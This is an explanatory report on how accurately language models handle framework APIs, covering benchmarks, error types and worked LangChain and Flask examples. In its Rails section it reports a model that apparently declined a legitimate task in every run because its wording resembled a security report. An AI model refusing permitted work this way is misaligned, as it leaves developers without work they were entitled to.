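# How reliable language models are on specialised software frameworks, and how their errors enter developers' work

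## What makes an answer about a software framework reliable?

Programmers build most software on code that other people wrote, and many now ask language models how to use it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text and code by predicting what should come next, based on the text it was trained on. Its answers about a particular framework sound equally confident whether or not the framework still works that way.

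Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a Python program that uses LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, to answer questions about a PDF file. The model returned about 60 lines with a sensible plan and the right components, but the program could not run because three import statements were faulty. One imported `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders`, although current versions of LangChain keep it in `langchain_community.document_loaders`, and the other two had similar faults.

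### Why nobody can guess the names

A library is ready-made code that a developer's program calls to do a task, such as drawing a chart or sorting a table. A framework is a larger body of ready-made code that calls the developer's code instead. Oregon State University's *An Upside Down Library* describes the reused code as sitting on top and controlling the application, with the developer's own code below it. A game engine, for example, runs the game and calls the developer's code at certain moments, such as when a player presses a key. A mistake in the developer's code can therefore go unnoticed until the framework calls that part.

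The API (application programming interface) is the set of named functions, classes and parameters through which a program uses a library or framework. A function is an operation, a class bundles data with functions (its "methods"), and a parameter is a setting that a function accepts. Any name in an API, including the name of a package, module or constant, is a symbol. Reference documentation lists all the symbols. The reference pages of Godot, a free game engine, give each method's exact name, the type of value it returns, and the name, type and default value of every parameter.

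Frameworks can contain a great many names. Summer Engine, a product built on Godot, has 1,032 classes in its build of Godot 4.6.1, all but eight of them Godot's own. Most of these classes also have methods. Gommers, van der Walt and colleagues (2023), in *NEP 52 — Python API cleanup for NumPy 2.0*, counted 562 names in the top level alone of NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays. Infinity and "not a number" had eight aliases between them. *Statistics For Nerds*, a page in a catalogue of Microsoft's .NET platform, lists 1,742,134 API entries across all the frameworks and packages in the catalogue.

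General programming skill tells a developer that a web framework must have some way to send a file. It doesn't tell them what the framework's designers called it, and the computer accepts only the exact spelling. There is some evidence on how far sensible people diverge here. Feitelson and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, gave developers descriptions of programming situations and asked them to supply names. They then estimated the chance that two developers would pick the same one, which is the sum of the squares of each name's share:

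$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2$$

If half a group picks one name and half another, two members chosen at random have a 50% chance of having picked the same name (0.5² + 0.5²). The median in the original study was 6.9%. A later experiment, *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021), got 4.9%, and *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) got 6.0%. These experiments used names inside made-up programs, whereas a public API usually follows house conventions that narrow the choice. A model whose training data included the documentation many times isn't guessing either. Still, the figures suggest that when the exact name is missing, a plausible substitute is unlikely to match it.

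A framework's names also change between versions, as its maintainers add symbols, rename them, move them to other modules, or deprecate them, which means marking them for removal while they still work. Even a minor release can change behaviour. In Godot 4.4, the method `store_8`, which writes a byte to a file, began to return true or false, where in 4.3 it had returned nothing. Godot's upgrade notes record whether such changes are source compatible (old source code still compiles) and binary compatible (existing compiled programs still load and behave as before). An answer about a framework is therefore right or wrong only for a particular version, and a developer may well not think to state the version, which was missing from the LangChain request above.

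### Where the answer comes from

A model can answer without documents or tools, using only the knowledge it stored in training (papers call this parametric knowledge). Its training cutoff is the date after which its training data includes little or no text. GPT-5.2's stated cutoff is August 2025, so its stored knowledge can't cover later changes to LangChain.

With retrieval, software finds relevant documents and places them in the model's prompt before it answers. *DocPrompting* (2022) was an early version for code. It searched a collection of documents, each describing a library, a function or an argument. Retrieval can also introduce errors, because the search can fetch the wrong page. In the experiments in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), the search used the wording of the task, which describes a goal and not the functions that would achieve it, so it could return similar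 functions instead of the one the code needed. Some models did slightly worse with the retrieved text than without it.

A coding agent is a model that can read files, run commands and revise its code after seeing the results. In principle this suits work with frameworks well, since the agent can try an import against the installed version and read any error message. Agents often deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that a maintainer reviews before merging.

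Each of these ways of answering has its own error rate, even for the same model and the same questions. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah et al., 2025) tested models on 328 Python problems, each for a stated version of a library, and checked the solutions with tests that the models never saw. GPT-4.1 solved 48.5% from stored knowledge and 58.5% with retrieved documentation. Inside Goose, a coding assistant with internet access and a command line, it solved 55.5%, but only 19.2% when Goose received the starter code without the problem description. These 2025 success rates are surely out of date, but the spread between them matters because each rate describes only one way of using the model.

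### Four tests

"Reliable" can mean several things here, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. An answer about a framework has to get through four tests:

1. Existence: every symbol it names exists in some version of the framework.
2. Version: every symbol exists in the version the developer has installed.
3. Execution: the code runs without error.
4. Task: the code does what the developer asked.

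For example, a developer using version 3.1 of Flask, a Python framework for websites, might want a visitor to click a link and download a text file as `report.txt`. Flask's `send_file` function does this, but someone relying on little more than Flask's changelog, *Changes*, could get the answer wrong at each stage.

A model might suggest `send_file(f, save_as="report.txt")`, which looks plausible but fails on existence, because Flask has never had a `save_as` parameter. It might instead suggest `attachment_filename="report.txt"`, which passes on existence but fails on version. Flask 2.0 renamed that parameter `download_name` in May 2021, and Flask 2.2 dropped the old name in August 2022.

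Suppose the model uses `download_name`, so every name in its answer is current, but opens the file with a plain `open("report.txt")`. Python opens files in text mode by default, and since version 2.0 `send_file` raises an error when it receives a text-mode file, so the code fails when it runs. Opening the file in binary mode fixes this, and the visitor's browser receives the right file. But unless the call also includes `as_attachment=True`, Flask labels the file "inline", and a browser will normally show inline text in a tab instead of saving it. The developer asked for a download, so the answer is still wrong, even though the code runs without an error.

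In each of these cases the site starts normally, because Flask calls the function containing the faulty line only when somebody clicks the link. A developer can therefore honestly say "I ran it and it was fine" about code that has never worked. The behaviour before Flask 2.0 was worse, because a text-mode file produced a success code and an empty download.

Published measurements usually apply one or two of these tests, and readers need to know which. The most common measure is the executable rate, the share of generated programs that run without error in the target version of the library. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower version that counts only programs that adopt the API change under test. This is reasonable, because a program can run simply by avoiding the new function, but the choice of denominator affects the result. When GPT-4o mini was given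 a short notice of each of 45 deprecations and no documentation, it used the replacement in 40 programs, of which 25 ran. That is 62.5% of the programs that used the replacement and 56% of all 45.

Ashik and colleagues also count code as fully correct if it runs successfully, so their figure can't reflect the inline download. Tests that check results, like those of Misra and colleagues, are a better measure of whether the code does its task, but only for the behaviour they check. Reading the code by hand is another way to apply the fourth test. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers compared the model's version of 212 code changes with the human version and traced how the model's code handled the inputs that had triggered each bug. Some of the patches fixed the bug in only some of the places where it occurred.

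Longer programs are harder to get right, since one wrong name is enough to stop a program. In the benchmarks for *MatClaw* (2026), an agent that does materials research by writing library calls, between 5% and 30% of answers were wrong without retrieval, depending on the kind of task. At the 5% rate, a ten-step job would finish without error about 60% of the time (0.95^10), assuming that errors occur independently at each step and nobody repairs them.

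### Names for the failures

An invented symbol is a name that exists in no version of the library. Majdoub and colleagues give the example of a program that tried to import `OpenAIGym` from OpenAI's Python library. An outdated call uses a name that was correct in an earlier version but that the maintainers have since renamed, moved, deprecated or removed, such as `attachment_filename`. The two can produce near-identical error messages, but an outdated call usually has a successor in the changelog, and it will work if the developer installs an old enough version. Neither fix is available for an invented symbol.

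Papers define "hallucination" differently. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses it for fluent output that is unfaithful to the input or makes no sense, and includes misuse of real functions. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) uses the term only for non-existent symbols and classes a real but unsuitable function as "API misuse". Majdoub and colleagues separate invented imports, deprecated imports and wrong paths, though a wrong path may have been correct in an earlier version. Hallucination rates from two studies may therefore count different things.

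A silent error is a mistake in code that compiles and runs but does the wrong thing, so no error message reveals it. The inline download is a mild case. Agents that can run code still make such errors. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 five attempts at each of 50 bugs from established Python projects. The agent submitted a patch every time, but on 19 of the bugs all five patches failed the project's tests. The tests exposed these mistakes, but anyone who checked only whether the agent had finished would have missed them.

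The last kind, the incomplete answer, is harder to call an error because what it says is true, but it leaves out something the developer's project needs. Flask once had a hook, `before_first_request`, that ran setup code once, just before the site served its first visitor. Flask 2.2 deprecated it and Flask 2.3 removed it in April 2023, with the advice to run setup code when creating the application. Code Maven's *Python Flask*, a tutorial with sample output from June 2020, describes the hook as often the cleaner way. A model that relies on the tutorial will give an outdated call, while one that relies on the changelog will give the official advice, which is correct but may be incomplete.

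OpenStack's *Drop before_first_request usage of Flask app*, a code change in a large open-source cloud project, shows what the advice can leave out. The developers moved their startup function into the code that creates the application, as Flask recommends, and also wrapped it in `app_context()`, which sets which application Flask code is working for. A one-line answer would probably have omitted the wrapper. In *Replacing before_first_request*, a GitHub discussion, one developer accepts the reasons for removing `before_first_request` but is still stuck. Their own framework is built on Flask and uses another library, which must read the application's secret key when it starts and register its pages before the first visitor arrives. Telling this developer to run setup code when creating the application would only repeat what they already know.

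## How often are general chat models right about APIs and frameworks?

Researchers at Purdue University made the first in-depth count a few months after ChatGPT appeared. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. This is a strict standard, since one false statement was enough for an answer to be counted.

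### The Purdue study

Kabir and colleagues chose questions of varying popularity and age. Roughly a third came from the most-viewed 10% on the site (about 28,750 views on average), a third from the middle, and a third from the least-viewed 10% (about 42 views). About half predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers pasted each question's title, text and tags into a fresh chat and kept the first answer.

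Two authors then labelled the answers sentence by sentence, using a list of possible errors that they had written and defined. They first labelled the same answers separately and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their first attempt scored 0.45, so they merged and redefined labels until they reached 0.83, then split the remaining answers between them. The whole process took about 216 hours. To decide whether a sentence was wrong, they compared it with the answer the asker had accepted on Stack Overflow and consulted official documentation, tutorials and blog posts.

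An answer passed only if no sentence in it contained an error. The answers averaged 266 tokens (perhaps 200 words), and one false remark next to working code was enough to put an answer in the 52% marked incorrect. Wrong API calls were much less common. Of the incorrect answers, 28% had faulty code, and 39% of the code faults were wrong uses of an API, library or function, which is about 6% of all answers (0.52 × 0.28 × 0.39). Some answers instead misdescribed an API in prose. The researchers counted these as factual errors, which appeared in about 19% of all answers and included many other mistakes. So the share of answers that got an API wrong was probably between 6% and 25%.

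Accuracy also varied with a question's popularity and age, which matters for specialised frameworks. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 55% of the popular questions but only 42% of the unpopular ones, and 53% of the questions from before ChatGPT's release but 42% of the later ones. Both differences were statistically significant, whereas it made little difference whether the question asked for an explanation, a procedure or a bug fix. Kabir and colleagues think the model did better where its training data had more on the topic, which seems right. It may also have done better on the older questions because its training data included the questions themselves and their accepted answers.

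The researchers ran a small check on GPT-4, which had only just come out. They picked 21 questions at random from those GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and GPT-4 got 6 of them right. Applied to all the wrong answers, that would cut the 52% error rate to about 37%, but the check is a weak basis for an estimate. With 21 questions, the true rate of correction could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. The check left out the questions GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, so it couldn't show whether GPT-4 got any of those wrong. And since a chat model's answers vary between attempts, GPT-3.5 would probably have corrected a few of its own failures on a second try.

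The free ChatGPT of early 2023 could neither search the web nor run code, and chat products now commonly do both. OpenAI has also moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2. The 52% figure describes one model at that time, so it is not a sound estimate for the tools developers are likely to use today.

### Short questions with one right answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on one fact at a time in *CodeSimpleQA*, which has 1,498 short questions, 782 in English and 716 in Chinese. The answer to one is `onRestart()`, the method Android calls when a user returns to a screen that had stopped.

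Eight part-time annotators collected about 1,500 factual statements from official documentation, GitHub, Stack Overflow and Chinese developer sites, and rewrote them as questions with answers. Senior engineers checked each pair against the source, and only the 312 questions that at least three reviewers agreed on were kept. The other 1,186 questions presumably came from the paper's two other listed sources, an existing collection of web questions and questions the team constructed itself. It's less clear how closely anyone checked those.

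A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline number is an F-score, which combines two shares: the share of all questions that the model got right, *c*, and its share right among the questions it attempted. If *a* is the share it attempted, the second quantity is *c*/*a*, and the harmonic mean of the two simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{1 + a}$$

*F* equals the share of all the questions a model gets right if it attempts every one, and is higher than that share if it declines some. For example, a model that attempts 90% of the questions and gets 60% of all the questions right has an *F* of 63.

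On the English questions, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had an average F-score of 46.7 and GPT-5 had 62.9. On the Chinese questions, they averaged 50.7 and 67.2. GPT-5 therefore answered at most 62.9% of the English questions correctly, and the exact share depends on how often it declined to answer. Yang and colleagues chart the share of unattempted questions for only a handful of models, which don't include GPT-4o or GPT-5. They comment only that Seed-Coder, a small model with 8 billion parameters, tends not to answer.

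The rest of the field spread widely. OpenAI's o3 averaged 61.2 in English, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 50.3, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 40.5, and the weakest small model managed 7.4. Each table also breaks the scores down into 21 subject columns with abbreviated headings. These are the English F-scores for the six subjects with the most questions:

| Subject column | Questions, both languages | GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | GPT-5 |
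|---|---|---|---|
| Web technologies (WT) | 277 | 45.5 | 64.2 |
| Programming languages (PL) | 252 | 51.5 | 68.4 |
| Software engineering (SE) | 180 | 36.9 | 58.0 |
| Operating systems (OS) | 125 | 44.4 | 54.3 |
| Databases (DB) | 93 | 39.5 | 48.8 |
| Mobile computing (MC) | 87 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Average over all questions | 1,498 | 46.7 | 62.9 |

The other fifteen are algorithms and data structures (ADS), artificial intelligence (AI), bioinformatics (BIO), computational science (CS), computer graphics (CG), computer systems (CSYS), cybersecurity (CYB), data science and analytics (DSA), emerging technologies (ET), game development (GD), human-computer interaction (HCI), information systems (IS), machine learning (ML), networks and communications (NC) and theory of computation (TOC). Two of the abbreviations are easy to misread, since most programmers would take CS to mean computer science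 and DSA to mean data structures and algorithms.

Many of these columns have too few questions to tell us much. Theory of computation has 11 questions across both languages, and nearly every model's English score in it is 0, 50 or 100, which suggests about two English questions. Even in mobile computing, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-5 could easily be luck. No column corresponds to a framework, so a model could score well on web technologies by knowing a lot about HTML and JavaScript and still do very badly on one particular web framework.

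The test probably also overstates the accuracy of models whose knowledge is out of date. Yang and colleagues built a companion training set of 66.9 million examples, and their instructions for generating it require answers that won't change over time. They give a question about the latest version of Python as an example of what to avoid. The style of the test questions suggests that they follow the same rule, in which case the test mostly avoids facts that change between framework releases.

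*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a larger test of the same general kind, has results for current models. Its authors work at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The test has 6,000 questions in six domains, including software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from first-party documentation and other recognised sources, adding a version number where the answer depends on one. One question asks which error JavaScript raises when code applies `delete` to `super.prop`. The models get no documents or tools and are told to answer only if confident.

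In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5 was allowed to abstain, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time and otherwise declined or gave a partial answer, so about half of all its replies were wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, at 36%, but guessed less, and Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked it first in software engineering on a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. All but one of the models attempted at least 65% of the questions, and the exception attempted 42%.

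Accuracy then rose quickly. GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 57% in spring 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67% by early autumn. The newest version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped the questions that had become too easy, but Claude Fable 5.2 still answered 79% of the remaining questions correctly. The model's net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12% and declined or half-answered the other 9%.

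The rise from 39% to 79% in about a year is large, and it happened without any search tool. But the 79% is an average across software, law, health, business and other subjects. Artificial Analysis publishes the software results only as relative scores on a colour scale, so outsiders can't tell what share of software questions Fable 5.2 gets right.

Neither of these tests checks whether a model knows how an API looked in a particular release, but *LibEvoBench* (June 2026) comes closer. Models have to give API names and parameters for a stated version of a library, and a name counts as correct only if it matches that version. The models tested were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5, all behind the current leading models.

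### Tests by the people who make the frameworks

Nobody appears to have repeated the Purdue study of whole answers to real programmers' questions on the leading models of December 2026. The available tests of current models come from framework makers, and nearly all of them measure coding agents. Their scores are therefore better read as an upper limit on how often a developer who pastes a question into a chat window will get a correct answer.

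Nuxt is a framework for building websites. In December 2026, Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations* listed a 100% success rate for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on the first try was 84%. All the percentages fit a set of 32 tasks, which would mean that it completed 27 on the first try and 31 in the end.

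Next.js, a rival web framework, publishes a similar table. In November 2026 five agents scored 100%, among them Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6 Astra scored 93% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 82%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 also reached 100% when given the framework's own documentation. However, this table counts a task as passed if any one of four attempts passes. If an agent succeeds on half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will pass such a task 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), while someone who asks once would see a 50% success rate.

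The same table lists older models, but their scores aren't directly comparable with those of newer ones. When the Next.js team adds a task, it doesn't rerun superseded models, and it counts tasks they never attempted as failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, last run in April 2026, scores 36% without the documentation and 64% with it. Some of the gap between 36% and 100% is therefore due to unattempted tasks, but the page doesn't give enough detail to say how much.

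The Rails Foundation commissioned a consultancy, Evil Martians, to test models on Ruby on Rails, one of the older web frameworks. The test has 21 tasks, and each model attempts each task three times. The foundation's *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and was tied with Claude Opus 5 for the top score in September. Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once.

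The August results show that some of these differences have little to do with knowledge of Rails. According to Ruby on Rails (2026), every model solved the same six tasks in every run, so the ranking depended only on the other fifteen. An earlier Claude Fable would have come first with about 95% if it had not failed all three runs of one task, whose wording resembled a report from a security test. The model seems to have declined the task as security work. Another task asked agents to erase a user's account to meet privacy rules, without making clear how much to erase. Only 8 of 24 runs succeeded, and the difficulty seems to be judgement more than API knowledge.

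Google's test for Android apps has the most careful statistics. *Evolving how LLMs are measured for Android* (Lopez-Latorre, 2026) put Claude Fable 5 first in July with 84.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 80.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 with 76.2. Google had just replaced the agent software that runs the models through the tasks, so it retested every model, and the scores shifted slightly although the models were the same. By 11 August, after Claude Opus 5, the GPT-5.6 models and several others were added, the top score on Android Developers' *Android Bench* was 91.8%, averaged over five runs of 100 tasks, with a likely range of 87.4% to 95.7%. The next three scores were 90.9, 90.8 and 90.2, so the order of the top four means almost nothing. The lowest score was 37%.

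Framework makers know their own APIs best and can see when a task has a wrong or outdated solution. They also have an interest in showing that agents work well with their product. It is mildly reassuring that Google, which sells its own model, still ranked other companies' models at the top in July. A bigger worry for the future is that Google publishes its tasks openly, which lets outsiders check them but also means they could end up in the next model's training data.

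### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

Models have certainly got much better, but these figures (48% right in 2023, 63% in 2025, and 79% or 100% in 2026) don't form a meaningful trend, because each depends on choices that differed between studies.

Measured accuracy depends on which questions are chosen. A third of the Purdue questions were ones that hardly anyone reads. If Kabir and colleagues had weighted the questions by how often people view them, the share of correct answers would have risen from 48% to almost exactly the 55% of the popular group. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from many labs and used the results to keep the set hard, so GPT-5's accuracy of 39% does not mean that it was wrong about most things a user might ask. When Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions in October 2026, most models' scores fell.

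Graders also need a correct answer to compare with, and for programming questions they have often used the accepted answer on Stack Overflow. These answers are a poor standard for an API that changes. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) estimated that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they examined were already obsolete when they were posted. Only 20.5% were ever updated. Readers point out problems in comments, but about a third of these comments lead to no change, according to earlier research cited by Bappon, Roy and colleagues (2026) in *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback*. They show one answer that still recommended `.getToken()` years after a comment had warned that it was deprecated.

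When an accepted answer is outdated, a grader that sees only that answer will mark the old call right and the current one wrong. Kabir and colleagues reduced this problem by also checking documentation.

Even when an accepted answer is up to date, it is one person's choice. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), researchers asked people which of two answers to a short question was better. They chose the site's accepted answer 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A small open model, LLaMA-3-8B, agreed with these people 76% of the time. The evaluators saw only the text of the question and answers, so some of the disagreement may come from answers that work well despite being poorly written.

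Scores also depend on who grades the answers. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Stack Overflow questions and used both models as judges. Claude's answers averaged 5.88 when Claude graded them and 7.21 when GPT-4o did, a difference about five times the 0.27 gap between the two models' overall averages. The researchers also suspect that much of the performance came from questions and answers the models had already seen in training. Purdue's human labellers also had trouble agreeing at first, but they measured their disagreement and worked on their definitions before they began labelling.

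Retrieval raised GPT-4.1's score by ten points in tests by Misra and colleagues, but the gap between retrieval and stored knowledge can be much larger. Yang and colleagues asked 100 questions about matters before 2024 and 100 about matters after it. A model they had trained on programming facts scored 42 on the older questions and 24 on the newer ones, while a system with retrieval scored 71 and 68.

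How the documentation reaches the model also matters. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, tested agents on new features of Next.js 16 and reported the results in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. Agents passed 100% of the tasks when their instructions always included a compressed index of the documentation. They passed at most 79% when similar material came as "skills", which an agent has to decide to open. Without a firm instruction to use the skills, they did no better than with no documentation.

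### From single facts to whole answers

The remaining mismatch is between facts and answers. Small error rates add up over the details of an answer, just as they do over the steps of a MatClaw job. A useful answer about a framework may depend on ten API details: an import, a couple of class names, several method names, and a few parameters with the right types. Suppose a model gets each detail right 97% of the time, and that errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is

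$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$$

so about one answer in four contains a mistake, from a model that would look superb on a quiz about single facts. To get nine answers in ten wholly right, it would need about 99% on each detail.

The same calculation can be run backwards on the Purdue result. If a typical ChatGPT answer in 2023 made ten checkable statements, an accuracy of about 93% per statement would leave 48% of answers free of errors. GPT-3.5 could therefore have been wrong in 52% of answers while getting 93% of statements right. The figure of ten statements is only an assumption, but the example shows why the Purdue percentage and the CodeSimpleQA scores can't be compared directly.

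Errors are surely not independent in practice. However they are distributed, at least 70% of answers in this example are wholly right, because ten details, each with a 3% error rate, can put errors in at most 30% of answers. The share rises to 97% if the ten details in an answer are always all right or all wrong.

The share of answers that are wholly right probably lies between 74% and 97%, because a model that is unreliable on one part of a framework tends to be unreliable on the rest. The Purdue gap between popular and unpopular questions suggests this. Suppose a model answers nine questions out of ten perfectly, but the tenth is about a framework it barely knows, and it gets each detail right only 70% of the time. Its average per detail is still 97%, and 90% of its answers are wholly right, rather than 74%. But the developer who asks the tenth question has only about a 3% chance of getting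 all ten details right.

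## What kinds of mistakes do the models make?

Some mistakes in API details are harder to find than others, even when they are equally likely. A missing import stops the program with an error that names it, but code that misuses a real function can run for months before anyone notices. The table lists seven kinds of mistake, roughly from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Mistake | Example | What usually reveals it |
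|---|---|---|
| Missing import | Using parts of AutoGen, a toolkit for AI agents, without `import autogen` | An error naming the undefined part |
| Wrong module path | `from langchain.chat_models import ChatOpenAI` | An import error when the program starts |
| Invented symbol | `from openai import OpenAIGym` | An error, but no successor to look up |
| Outdated call | Flask's `attachment_filename` | An error in new versions, at most a warning in slightly older ones |
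| Wrong or invented parameter | `CountVectorizer(punctuation_pattern=...)` | An error in most Python code, often nothing from a web service |
| Wrong claim about behaviour | Expecting a gap-filling tool to keep every column | Odd results, if somebody checks them |
| Omitted step | Moving Flask startup code without the `app_context()` wrapper | A test, or a reader who knows the framework |

This order is only a tendency. The compiler for a language such as Rust rejects an invented method before the program runs, whereas Python raises an error only when it reaches the call. An invented method in a rarely used part of a Python program can therefore go unnoticed for longer than a wrong setting that changes the first screen.

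### A hundred programs for fast-changing frameworks

In the exploratory part of their October 2026 paper, Majdoub and colleagues counted import errors in programs written by models including Mistral and DeepSeek. They collected about 400 public Python projects built on frameworks for AI applications, such as LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, and picked 100 of them. ChatGPT wrote a request describing what each project did, two of the researchers corrected it, and the models wrote programs from the corrected requests.

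Two annotators then compared the imports with the official documentation. They checked that each package existed, that the module path led to the named class, and that the program imported everything it used and had no unused imports. They went through the first 25 files together to settle the categories, then labelled the other 75 separately, meeting after each batch of 25 to resolve differences. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.86). They found at least one import error in 84 of the 100 files, and 228 errors in all.

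| Import error | Errors | Share of errors | Files affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong module path | 93 | 40.8% | 81 |
| Missing import | 79 | 34.6% | 54 |
| Invented import | 28 | 12.3% | 25 |
| Deprecated import | 17 | 7.5% | 17 |
| Unused import | 11 | 4.8% | 9 |

Unused imports are untidy but harmless. Only about one in eight of the remaining errors were names that don't exist, which is what people usually have in mind when they complain about AI code. Far more often, the model named a real component from roughly the right library but gave the wrong path for it. Nearly every faulty program, 81 files in all, had at least one error of this kind.

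The sample is narrow, so the 84% shouldn't be applied to other frameworks. Majdoub and colleagues chose these frameworks because their makers reorganise them so often, and requests about Flask or NumPy would surely produce fewer wrong import paths. The annotators checked only imports, so a program that passed could still call a function with the wrong arguments or rely on it to do something it doesn't do.

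A later experiment in the same paper, designed to test a repair system, also ran GPT-5 without help. It made 168 import errors in 300 programs, or 0.56 per program, compared with 2.28 per program in the exploratory study. Mistral and DeepSeek-V3 also made far fewer errors in this experiment (1.0 and 0.65 per program), so the whole improvement can't be attributed to GPT-5. The tasks were different, and the exploratory study doesn't identify the exact versions of its models.

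GPT-5 also made a different mix of mistakes. The most common were deprecated libraries (49), wrong paths (35), missing imports (29), invented names (28) and unused imports (27). Mistral made nearly twice as many errors in total but invented only 20 names, so a model's overall error rate is a poor guide to how often it makes names up.

### One LangChain answer, line by line

GPT-5.2's program for answering questions about a PDF file, also from Majdoub and colleagues, starts with seven imports. Two of them, `os` and `typing`, come with Python and are fine. The other five are LangChain's:

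| GPT-5.2's import | Import for the current version |
|---|---|
| `from langchain.document_loaders import PyPDFLoader` | `from langchain_community.document_loaders import PyPDFLoader` |
| `from langchain_text_splitters import RecursiveCharacterTextSplitter` | The same |
| `from langchain.vectorstores import FAISS` | `from langchain_community.vectorstores import FAISS` |
| `from langchain_openai import OpenAIEmbeddings, ChatOpenAI` | The same |
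| `from langchain.chains import RetrievalQA` | `from langchain_classic.chains import RetrievalQA` |

`PyPDFLoader` reads the file, the text splitter cuts it into passages, and `FAISS` stores the passages in a searchable index. The two OpenAI components connect the program to OpenAI's models, and `RetrievalQA` uses the search results to answer questions. All of these components exist.

The faulty first line was once normal code. CERN's notebook *Semantic Search with Vector Databases and LLM* contains the same import, while LangChain's own tutorial, *Build a semantic search engine*, loads the class from `langchain_community`.

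The three errors probably have a single cause. According to LangChain's migration guide, in version 1 the developers cut the `langchain` package down to what an agent needs. They moved the older "chains" and the re-exports from `langchain-community` to a separate package, `langchain-classic`. A re-export lets developers import a class from one package as well as from the package it comes from. Removing the re-exports broke the loader and `FAISS` lines, and moving the chains broke the third line. GPT-5.2's five lines would probably have worked together just before version 1. An annotator would count three errors, although the model was missing only one fact about LangChain.

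In the forum post *Issues importing langchain.chains,langchain.prompts after installing LangChain v1(1.2.3) modular packages*, Muhammad-Hassan-Deve reported that the `RetrievalQA` line failed with "No module named 'langchain.chains'". The message doesn't show that the module has moved, so a beginner would have trouble working that out. The poster guessed that the packaging had changed and asked whether to go back to an older version.

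Somebody replied with the `langchain_classic` import shown in the table and pointed out that the `RetrievalQA` class is itself deprecated. Correcting the import path is a reasonable quick fix, but the program then runs on an outdated class, and the developer no longer sees the error message that would have prompted them to look for the replacement.

### Wrong parameters can fail quietly

Models can invent parameters that a function doesn't have. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that added `punctuation_pattern` to `CountVectorizer`, a scikit-learn tool that turns text into word counts. The name is plausible because the tool has a real parameter called `token_pattern`, but the code fails as soon as the line runs, since Python normally raises an error for a parameter that doesn't exist.

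Web services are often less strict. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four requests to one service that filters records by seniority and company size. The correct request, with `vp` for seniority and `51,200` for size, returned 28,417 results. Writing the size as `51-200` returned 160,884, the same number as leaving out the size filter. Writing `vice_president` instead of `vp` returned none.

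All four replies had a success code and no error field. A developer might suspect that 160,884 results is wrong, but zero results looks the same as a correct search that found nothing.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports the same problem on iNaturalist, a site for recording wildlife sightings. When a request had the right parameter name but the date in the wrong format, the service ignored the date and returned the unfiltered count. Some of the other public services tested rejected unknown parameters. How soon a developer learns of a wrong parameter therefore depends partly on how the service was built.

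### Real names, wrong behaviour

Some mistakes involve no wrong name. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi, 2025) begins with an example from scikit-learn. With `strategy="mean"`, `SimpleImputer` fills each gap in a table with the average of its column. A column that contains only gaps has no average, so `SimpleImputer` drops it. The table in the example had two columns, the second empty, and the code crashed when a later line tried to read the second column.

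This code is correct for most tables. It fails only when a column is empty, and the error appears at the line that reads the result, not the line that caused it. If the table had a third column, there might be no error, because the tool would drop column two, column three would move into its place, and the program would continue with the wrong numbers.

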